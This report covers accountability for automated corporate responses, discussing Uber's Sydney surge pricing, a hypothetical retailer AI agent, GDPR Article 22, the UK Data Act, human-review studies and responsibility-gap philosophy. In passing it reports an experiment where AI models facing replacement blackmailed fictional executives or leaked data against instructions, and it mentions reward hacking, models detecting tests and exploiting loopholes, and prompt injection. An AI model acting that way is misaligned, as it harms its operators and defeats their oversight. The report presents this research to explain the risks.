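# Fully Automated Corporate Responses to New Information, and Who Is Accountable for Them

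## What an automated corporate response is

An automated corporate response is a company's reaction to new information that software chooses and carries out without a person deciding in between. Airlines reprice seats, banks block suspicious card payments and shops reorder stock this way. The information that starts the response, whether true or false, is its trigger. People shape the response beforehand through design-time input, which is the goals, rules, limits, training data and permissions they give the software. An automated response lacks run-time input, which is a person's decision, approval or veto on the particular response. People disagree about how much a person must do for it to count as run-time input.

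One well-documented case is Uber's pricing during a hostage siege in Sydney. On the morning of Monday 15 December 2014, a gunman took 18 people hostage in a café in the central business district. Many people hurrying to leave the area tried to book a car through Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber's software raises fares when ride requests exceed the available cars, a practice known as surge pricing, and it did so during the siege. CNN Money (2014) reported fares at four times their level before the siege. Bajekal, writing for *Time*, reported that the app showed customers a minimum fare of A$100 (US$82).

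Fares could rise without anyone at Uber approving the increase or even knowing about the siege. Several hours into the siege, staff at Uber's Sydney office defended the fares in a tweet, saying they had gone up "to encourage more drivers to come online" (reproduced in Netimperative, 2014). After an outcry, the company backed down within an hour of its first message, according to The Conversation. It made rides out of the district free while still paying drivers the premium rate (The Register, 2014). It also promised refunds for earlier journeys, which CNN Money's same-day report put at up to A$200 per user. Eight days later, Curran (2014) wrote in *An Apology*, a post on Uber's website, that the company had refunded all the higher fares in full.

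Curran's post also separates the start of surge pricing from the decision to continue it, a distinction that press coverage tended to miss. Surge pricing began automatically, she wrote, but "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision." The rise in fares was an automated response, but people chose to keep it going once staff knew of the siege and were tweeting about it. People had also made an earlier choice about emergency fares. Uber had drawn criticism when prices doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and in July 2014 it announced a cap on fares during emergencies in the United States. The Conversation reported that Uber did not apply the cap in Sydney.

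### Four steps, and what goes wrong at each

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can mix the levels. In a company's response, these functions become four steps: a trigger arrives, and software interprets it, chooses what to do and acts. A response is automated in the sense used here when software both chooses and acts without a person, even if a person supplies the trigger, for instance by typing a complaint into a chat window. A system that interprets the news but leaves the choice to a manager falls outside the definition.

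The trigger may be false, out of date or planted, and the risk depends largely on where the software gets its information. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts a system limited to an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted staff with one that can browse the web, which contains untrusted data. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text on the web that the software follows as an instruction.

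An automated system can detect a real event and still misinterpret it. The rush of requests in Sydney was real, but the pricing software, as Uber described it, compared requests with available cars, and those two numbers look much the same during a siege as during a football final. Systems built on language models also sometimes invent figures or facts.

At the choosing step, the software may have an accurate picture and still select an action nobody wanted, usually because its goal leaves out something people took for granted. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, uses the term "reward hacking" for software that optimises an outcome in a way its developers did not intend. The paper also gives an example in which no one can find out afterwards which step failed. A household cleaning robot injures an infant. It may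 have misidentified the infant as rubbish, which would be an error of interpretation, or it may have identified the infant correctly and determined that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

The action itself can also go wrong. Software can call the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong input, exceed its permissions or flood another system with requests. Some of its actions are harder to undo than others. IMDA contrasts scheduling a meeting, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to someone outside the company, which is not. Errors can also spread between pieces of software. In IMDA's supply-chain example, one produces a made-up inventory figure, and others that receive it have no basis for rejecting it and order far too much or far too little stock.

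### Fixed rules, trained models and AI agents

How far a company could have seen a response coming depends a good deal on the sort of software that produced it.

The oldest kind of automated response follows fixed rules that a person has written, such as "if stock falls below 200 units, order 500 more." The same input always produces the same output, so the Law Commission describes these systems as more predictable than those that learn. The makers can work out by hand the response to any trigger they think of. Problems arise when they fail to anticipate a trigger, or the circumstances behind a familiar one. As Uber describes it, surge pricing behaves like a fixed rule. Uber could predict that a rush of requests would raise fares, but it also needed to foresee that the requests might come from people fleeing a gunman.

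A trained model gets its rule from data. Developers give it many past cases, such as card payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases. Nobody writes the rule down, and often nobody can work it out from the finished model, a property the Law Commission calls opacity. The developers know what form the output will take (a fraud score, a demand forecast, a price) and can measure how often the model is wrong on test cases, but it is much harder to predict what it will do with a particular unusual case. The Law Commission gives the example of AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, which made a move that expert observers thought unwise but that proved sound later in the game. Similarly, a pricing model can have an excellent error rate and still respond to a once-in-a-decade event in a way that surprises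 its developers.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps. IMDA describes an agent as having a language model that does the planning, written instructions that set its role and limits, memory that keeps information for later use, and tools that let it act in other systems, such as by changing a database record or making a payment. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides when and how to act. An agent that has access to the payment system but must follow a strict written procedure has a wide action-space and little autonomy. Telling the same agent to use its best judgement increases its autonomy without changing its permissions.

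The makers and the deployer (the company that puts the system to use in its business) can foresee roughly what an agent is able to do, because somebody granted it each tool, but they cannot list the sequences of steps it might put together from those tools. They also cannot rely on a written prohibition. The Law Commission reports an experiment in which a leading AI developer gave 16 advanced models simple office tasks and an email account inside a fictitious company, then told them that the company would replace them or that its goals had changed. Some of the models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to fictional competitors, in some cases after explicit instructions not to. The experiment shows that an instruction can fail, but because the situation was contrived, it does not indicate how often models would behave this way in an ordinary business.

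*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release had become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. IMDA recommends that companies introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them, because no one can anticipate every risk beforehand. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that IMDA updated its framework in May 2026 with case studies from companies and kept its basic structure.

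A company can foresee harm from an agent even if it may have no idea which error the agent will make, because it can know that the agent will make some. The Law Commission makes this general point about AI when it says that "unexpected outcomes are expected". The company can also get a fair idea of the worst possible harm from the agent's permissions, since an agent that can only read a database, for example, cannot delete its contents.

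Companies combine these kinds of software. An agent may get a demand forecast from a trained model, while a fixed rule caps the price it can set. Few figures show how much of this runs without people, and they date quickly. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms said they already used AI. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from the same survey that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and about 55% involved some automated decision-making. The survey covered AI and machine learning, so it probably missed many responses that run on fixed rules.

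### A retailer at 02:10

Uber had staff at work in Sydney who could switch the higher fares off. An invented example removes them.

At 02:10, while everyone at a retailer is asleep, its AI agent reads a false report that a port has closed. By 02:12 the agent has raised 4,000 prices, cancelled orders with suppliers and emailed customers.

Researchers have already described most of the parts of an automated corporate response. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI agents in manufacturing, covers business agents that continuously monitor supply-chain risks, simulate their consequences and draw up contingency plans. *Flowr* (2026), which presents a system of agents for supermarket supply chains, discusses an earlier design by Ren and colleagues in which seven agents detect signs of disruption, trace them through a network of suppliers and recommend what to do. Unlike the agents in that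 design, the retailer's agent also has permission to carry out what it recommends.

The trigger was false, but the interpretation was reasonable, since a closed port does threaten supplies. The choices might have been defensible if the port had really closed. The actions went through because someone had earlier given the agent access to the price list, the ordering system and the mailing list. In the morning staff can restore the prices, but they cannot unsend the emails, and a supplier may already have sold the cancelled goods to somebody else.

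### Who might have to answer for it

Accountability, liability and moral responsibility are easy to confuse. Accountability means having to explain an act and bear the consequences. Uber was accountable for the Sydney fares in this sense, because public pressure led it to explain them, apologise and pay. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit, regardless of the law. One can exist without the others. For example, the retailer might owe a supplier money for a cancelled order although nobody there did anything blameworthy, and an engineer who knew that the news feed was unreliable and kept quiet might deserve blame without owing anyone money.

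The agent itself is not a candidate for liability, at least in England. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that sets out how English law applies to new technology. AI has no legal personality, the taskforce concluded, so it can neither owe duties nor incur liability. That leaves people and companies, and for the retailer's two minutes there are quite a few:

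- The retailer as a company. It is the deployer, and IMDA's guidance starts from the position that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do.
- Its directors and managers, who decide what the business may use agents for and how much data the agents may reach.
- Its staff, including the people who specified and tested the agent, those who were supposed to secure it against attack, and anyone whose job was to monitor it.
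- The developer, which is often several firms. One trains the model, another builds the agent on top of it, and others supply the tools that connect it to outside systems.
- The data supplier. This could be the firm that prepared the training data or, in this case, the service that passed on the false report.
- The owner. Shareholders gain when the agent does well and ordinarily risk no more than they invested. Their position matters more in the companies that, under some 2026 proposals, an AI agent would manage.

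An AI system can cause harm for which no person or company is liable, even when there are many candidates. The Law Commission calls this a "liability gap" and thinks it is more likely when the system is highly autonomous. It adds that the law already leaves some harms without a remedy when only humans are involved, so a gap is not necessarily a defect.

Whether there is a gap in the retailer's case depends largely on three legal ideas. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing has to show that the other side owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. The taskforce expects negligence to be the main route in England for victims who have no contract to rely on. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. In English law it rarely applies to AI, and when it does, the AI is typically part of a physical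 product, unlike the retailer's agent.

Attribution is the set of legal rules that make an act or a state of mind a company's own. A company can send an email or believe a news report only through someone or something else, and an English court trying a company for a crime will generally look for a human whose act and state of mind it can treat as the company's. At 02:12, no human at the retailer knew about the report, the prices or the emails.

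## What counts as no human input, and where the law requires a person

People at the retailer shaped the night's response when they set the agent up, long before 02:10. Every automated system has design-time input like this, so if it counted, no response could lack human input. The term "no human input" is therefore useful only if it means that no person gives input at run time before the response takes effect.

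Human input counts only if a person gives it after the triggering report arrives and before the company responds. Suppose a manager at the retailer hears on Monday evening that dockers may strike, and tells the agent to raise prices if the port closes. Four hours later the agent reads that the port has closed and raises them. Her instruction was recent and quite specific, but it was design-time input because she gave it before there was any report to assess. If she had read the report herself and then told the agent to go ahead, that would have been run-time input. If a manager restores the prices at 08:00, that is a new decision, and the overnight increase remains an automated response.

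### Four hard cases

Many companies put a person somewhere in the process, and it is often unclear whether that person provides run-time input. It helps to ask whether the person considered the particular response and whether an objection from them would have changed it. For example, an analyst who studies every alert may have no way to stop a response, and a manager who has the power to cancel it may never open the message.

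A clerk who approves 300 decisions an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is enough to check that a product photo shows the right product but far too little to check a loan application. The clerk's rejection rate is also evidence of whether the review is real. If the software gets 3% of cases wrong in tests, an eight-hour day of 2,400 decisions will contain about 72 errors, and a clerk who rejects nothing all day is not reviewing in any useful sense. A low rejection rate is weaker evidence when nobody has measured the software's error rate, because the software may be good.

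A second company gives its staff ten minutes to veto each response, and nobody ever does. Someone may have read the response and been content with it, or nobody may have looked. Only the first is run-time input, and the company can't tell which happened unless it records who opened each response. The chance to intervene is worth having, but it is only part of the system's design until someone reviews a response.

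Batch approval is harder to classify, because a person's input covers only the information they are shown. A manager sees the summary "4,000 price changes, average increase 6%" and approves it with one click. She has made a real decision about the batch, since she could have refused it, but she has not decided on the one item whose price went up ninefold, because the summary did not show it.

The last company has its staff review only the cases that the software flags as doubtful, so only those cases get run-time input. This can be a sensible use of people's time, but it depends on the software flagging the cases it gets wrong. The retailer's agent had no information that cast doubt on the report about the port, so it would not have flagged its response.

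The answer can therefore differ between responses from the same system, so the usual label for systems with a reviewer, "human in the loop", is a poor guide to what happened in any given case.

### When the law treats a decision as solely automated

Data protection law draws this line, but only for decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars companies from making a decision about someone "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by a law that sets safeguards, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects the rule with human dignity because it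 protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

Most of what the retailer's agent did falls outside Article 22. It raised prices for everyone, which is not a decision about any individual, and a supplier that is a company has no rights under the GDPR. Article 22 would have applied if the agent had refused customers credit, and might have applied if it had set each customer's price from that customer's own data. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists dynamic pricing among the practices that may affect someone significantly. So for a large share of automated corporate responses, data protection law does not require a person to be involved.

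Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to escape it by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Uber drivers went to the Dutch courts after the company deactivated accounts that its software had linked to suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in several of the deactivations had been little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

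A decision can also be split between two companies, so that one produces a score and the other formally decides. This was the issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21 in the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused OQ a loan based on information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

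The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. One reason was that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank could deny responsibility because it had not calculated the score, and SCHUFA because it had not refused the loan. The other was the factual finding, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

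A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, found it less clear that a score can be a decision, and noted that the CJEU had relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The concern is fair, because the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. A lender that approves a third of low-scoring applicants after reviewing their circumstances might well not be relying strongly on the score, and a national court would have to establish this from the lender's records.

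The ruling affects accountability as well as the definition. A firm that supplies an input can count as having made the decision, and take on the legal duties that follow, even if it has never dealt with the customer.

In the UK, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person from their data. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the government make regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament, specifying which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

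Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer should assess the decision while they can still affect it, have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. They should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, since it happens long before there is a specific outcome to influence.

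On this reading, a decision does not have enough human input if the veto window goes unused or the software does not flag the case for review. Batch approval is not enough either, unless the manager looks at each person's case. The clerk's review might be enough if 12 seconds were long enough to weigh the facts, but that is hard to imagine for a decision with significant effects. The ICO's example of sufficient human input is an HR manager who receives an automatic alert about an employee's lateness, reviews the attendance data and decides whether to issue a warning.

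The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The ten-minute window would provide that opportunity even if nobody ever looked. Parliament evidently could have written the same test for companies, but it wrote one based on human involvement instead.

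One part of the guidance is hard to reconcile with the idea that human input at the design stage never counts. The ICO says that when a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the business has made the decision, and the software that rejects a card only applies it. I think a reader could fairly object that this explanation would cover any fixed rule.

But the ICO confines it to simple rules that don't involve evaluating a person. When software weighs someone's rental history and payment behaviour to decide whether they may rent a flat, the system makes the judgement, whoever built it. For fixed rules, the legal category is therefore narrower than this report's. Here, stock software that orders 500 units when stock falls below a set level produces an automated response, even though a person decided in advance exactly what it would do.

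Companies often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. The ICO had already warned in 2019 that a decision may remain solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) still found companies applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

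### Where a person must decide, or be available

Under these laws, human review before a decision helps determine whether the decision is solely automated, while a company may be required to give the person affected a review afterwards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, draws this distinction.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that relies on the contract or consent exception can let software decide, but it must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, says in guidance quoted by the ICO that the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The UK Act has similar safeguards and adds a duty to tell people about the decision. Companies in the UK may now make most such decisions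 automatically, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026).

People can't contest a decision they don't understand. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's ruling in case C-203/22 on what explanation the firm owed her. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may help to say how far different data would have changed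 the result. This is probably the most practical approach for a trained model, because nobody wrote its rule down. A firm that claims trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

None of this requires a company to have a person make the original decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive does require this of companies that organise work through software, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Under Article 10, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The platform must also give the people who oversee its systems the training and authority to override them, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. Workers can ask for a review of the decision.

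This is about the clearest ban on an automated response in the law discussed here. If a delivery app detects apparent fraud and suspends the courier a minute later without anyone deciding to, it breaks the rule even if the courier was cheating. The directive leaves open how much work the person must do, so it may still allow a review as brief as the clerk's 12 seconds. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A directive does not normally bind private companies by itself, so couriers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for a national law before the ban protects them.

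Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many tools for hiring, managing workers and judging creditworthiness. The overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

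Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. In that case, at least two people must in general separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 even if most of its decisions had no run-time input, but it would still owe Article 22's safeguards to every applicant. Stock ordering and ordinary retail pricing are not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 probably would not apply to the retailer's agent.

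Article 14 was due to apply to hiring and credit systems from August 2026, but this has been postponed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal was part of the "digital omnibus", a package amending the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo (2026) gives an overview in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The postponed deadlines have been law since July, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus*.

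The GDPR part is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22, which could have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The member states' first compromise draft dropped the change, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A June note from the Council's presidency, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), does not list Article 22 among the GDPR changes. The member states agreed their position on 21 October. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

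### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

All these rules rely on the person reviewing a machine's output to notice when it is wrong, but experiments suggest that people often miss such errors.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. They controlled the quality of the CVs and varied the race that the names and affiliations suggested. Without AI, or when the recommendations were racially unbiased, participants chose candidates of each group at equal rates. When the recommendations were biased towards one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant.

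*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers needed guidance on when to override the AI.

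Discrimination is hard to spot in a single case, since each recommendation may look reasonable. Medical errors are easier to measure because there is a right answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model. One group received only correct suggestions, and the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. The trial was small, but these doctors knew more about AI's failings than most reviewers will, and the errors still made their diagnoses less accurate.

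Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from an AI system, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%, so even they misjudged most of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

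These participants were making a decision with a machine's advice. A reviewer who only has to click "approve" on a finished response has less reason to think it through, so ordinary corporate review may catch fewer errors than these results suggest. The experimenters also planted far more errors than a good system would make. A good system would leave reviewers fewer errors to catch, but people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. As software improves and its errors become rarer, a reviewer may well become less likely to catch each one.

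Adding a person can make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used systems weaker than today's, so a reviewer would probably lower average accuracy on more tasks now. Review on those tasks needs some other justification, such as catching the occasional disaster or giving the affected person someone to argue with.

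### False comfort, and the reply that design decides

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. He also thinks the policies do harm by making it easier to adopt flawed systems. Officials can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and nobody asks whether the algorithm should be used. That person can then be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing.

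His argument also applies to companies, and Article 22 strengthens it. If a company's human review counts as meaningful, the article no longer covers its decisions, and the people affected lose the safeguards for solely automated ones. If the reviewer then catches no mistakes, those people are worse off than if the company had admitted that software decided. The Amsterdam ruling shows that courts can recognize when a review is not meaningful, but the drivers had to litigate for years, and most people who lose an account or a loan will not sue.

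Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from bad design, and some evidence supports them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept a machine's suggestion, such as having them first commit to their own answer. In an experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. Wilson and colleagues also found that participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes.

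Both improvements were partial, though, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people liked the most effective designs least. A company under pressure to approve 300 decisions an hour is unlikely to choose a design its staff find slow and annoying. Design can improve review, but the law mostly regulates who the reviewer is and what powers they have, and the doctors in Pakistan had both training and the freedom to disagree. Green's proposal addresses this more directly by requiring an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

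Companies could meet a standard like that without much new technology. Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A company could test its clerk the same way, by inserting 20 decisions it knows are wrong into the day's 2,400 and counting how many the clerk rejects. It would have to keep the planted decisions from taking effect. When a response finishes in two minutes while everyone is asleep, there is no clerk to test, so the company has to rely on limits and stop mechanisms it sets beforehand.

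## The argument that nobody is morally responsible

Nobody at the retailer decided to raise 4,000 prices at 02:10, and the agent that raised them is software. If the response hurts people, someone may seem to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument for it that most later writers discuss:

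1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system lack that control and foresight for some of the things it does.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for those things.

Matthias takes the control requirement from ordinary moral practice. Suppose a NASA technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We wouldn't blame the technician or anyone else, and society would bear the cost. With most machines, though, the maker hands control to the user by specifying what the machine will do. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

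A learning system upsets this arrangement because its behaviour depends partly on what happens to it after it leaves the factory. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. The wait is not a defect either, because the system has to make some mistakes to learn.

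Matthias gives little argument that the system itself cannot deserve blame, because he is interested in the human side. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, likewise assumes that only humans can be responsible agents. Matthias also assumes, without saying so, that the makers, the users and the system are the only candidates for blame. If a company can deserve blame in its own right, all three premises could be true and the company could still be to blame.

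He concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face the gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does, so it is hard to blame any one of them.

### Blame for switching the system on

One objection to the premise that users lack control is that people who use an unpredictable system have usually chosen to use it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has enough control to be blamed when it kills the wrong person. The commander couldn't foresee that death but could have left the weapon switched off. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, take a similar view of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public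 roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. By the same reasoning, a retail manager who lets an agent cancel any number of orders overnight can't escape blame by saying that the particular cancellations were a surprise.

The best reply is that using a risky system is often reasonable. Matthias gives the example of software that detects lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. It will sometimes tell healthy people that they have cancer, but its makers designed it to very rarely miss a cancer, which is the more dangerous error. Similarly, a retailer might have tested its agent well, limited its permissions and had good evidence that it made fewer mistakes than human buyers. Its managers would have done nothing wrong by switching the agent on, so they could not be blamed for a reckless choice.

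*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses a stronger version of the objection, made by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. In the example, hospital managers let a machine divide money between treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why delegating should change that. Danaher answers that people can be right to delegate a decision even if it turns out badly, as when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator. The comparison is imperfect because an arbitrator, unlike a machine, can be asked to justify the ruling and can deserve blame for it.

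Much of this disagreement is about how precisely someone must foresee a harm. Matthias requires foresight of the particular act, and he dismisses statistics about how often a machine performs well because they don't rule out an error. But if you lend your car to a drunk friend and he crashes, you deserve some blame even though you couldn't have known where he would crash. Foreseeing the kind of harm seems to be enough there, and most companies that use agents can foresee the kinds of harm they might cause. This leaves a narrower group of cases, in which a careful company takes a reasonable risk and someone gets hurt.

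### Designing for control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias describes only one of four gaps:

- A culpability gap, his subject, exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own decisions to each other, like a doctor who can't tell a patient how she reached an AI-assisted diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because it relies on a private firm's system.
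- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

A company can have one of these gaps without another. For example, the retailer's staff might work out from the agent's records exactly why it cancelled the orders, and still find that nobody deserved blame.

To prevent the gaps, the two philosophers propose designing for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the people, software and procedures together to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. A sensible buyer would want a second source before cancelling orders over a port closure, so the retailer's system should wait for one. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its abilities and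 limits, and to recognise and be able to meet their own responsibility for what it does. At the retailer, this might be a manager who knows that the agent can act on false news and has the power to restrict its permissions.

If this is right, people can have the control that blame requires without steering each act, so the premise that makers and users lack control is false for a well-designed system, though it may be true for a badly designed one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and that many autonomous systems may not meet their conditions. Their proposal is therefore more useful for preventing gaps than for proving that none exist. Under their proposal, however, a company that could have put a competent manager in charge of the agent and didn't may also deserve blame for that.

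### Many hands and moral crumple zones

Organisations had responsibility gaps long before they had learning software. So many people can contribute to an outcome that it is hard to find anyone whose part was bad enough to deserve serious blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. At the retailer, one employee writes the agent's goal, another connects the news feed and a third gives the agent access to the ordering system. A manager approves the launch, assuming somebody has tested what happens when the news is false. Each of them may have made a small mistake, and perhaps none of them knew enough to see the danger.

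The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains that when a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation while indicating that it had not, so the technician repeated the dose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the accidents to illustrate the problem of many hands, because the number of programmers and executives who had worked on the machine obscured the responsibility of key individuals. This problem does not depend on software that learns, so a company could replace its agent with entirely predictable software and still have a responsibility gap.

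Often, though, somebody does get blamed, and it may be the wrong person. Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when they are blamed for a failure they had little control over. The operator absorbs the blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, except that this protects the technology's reputation instead of a person.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off emergency pumps during an accident because they thought too much water was flowing. This made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the pipe that clogged.

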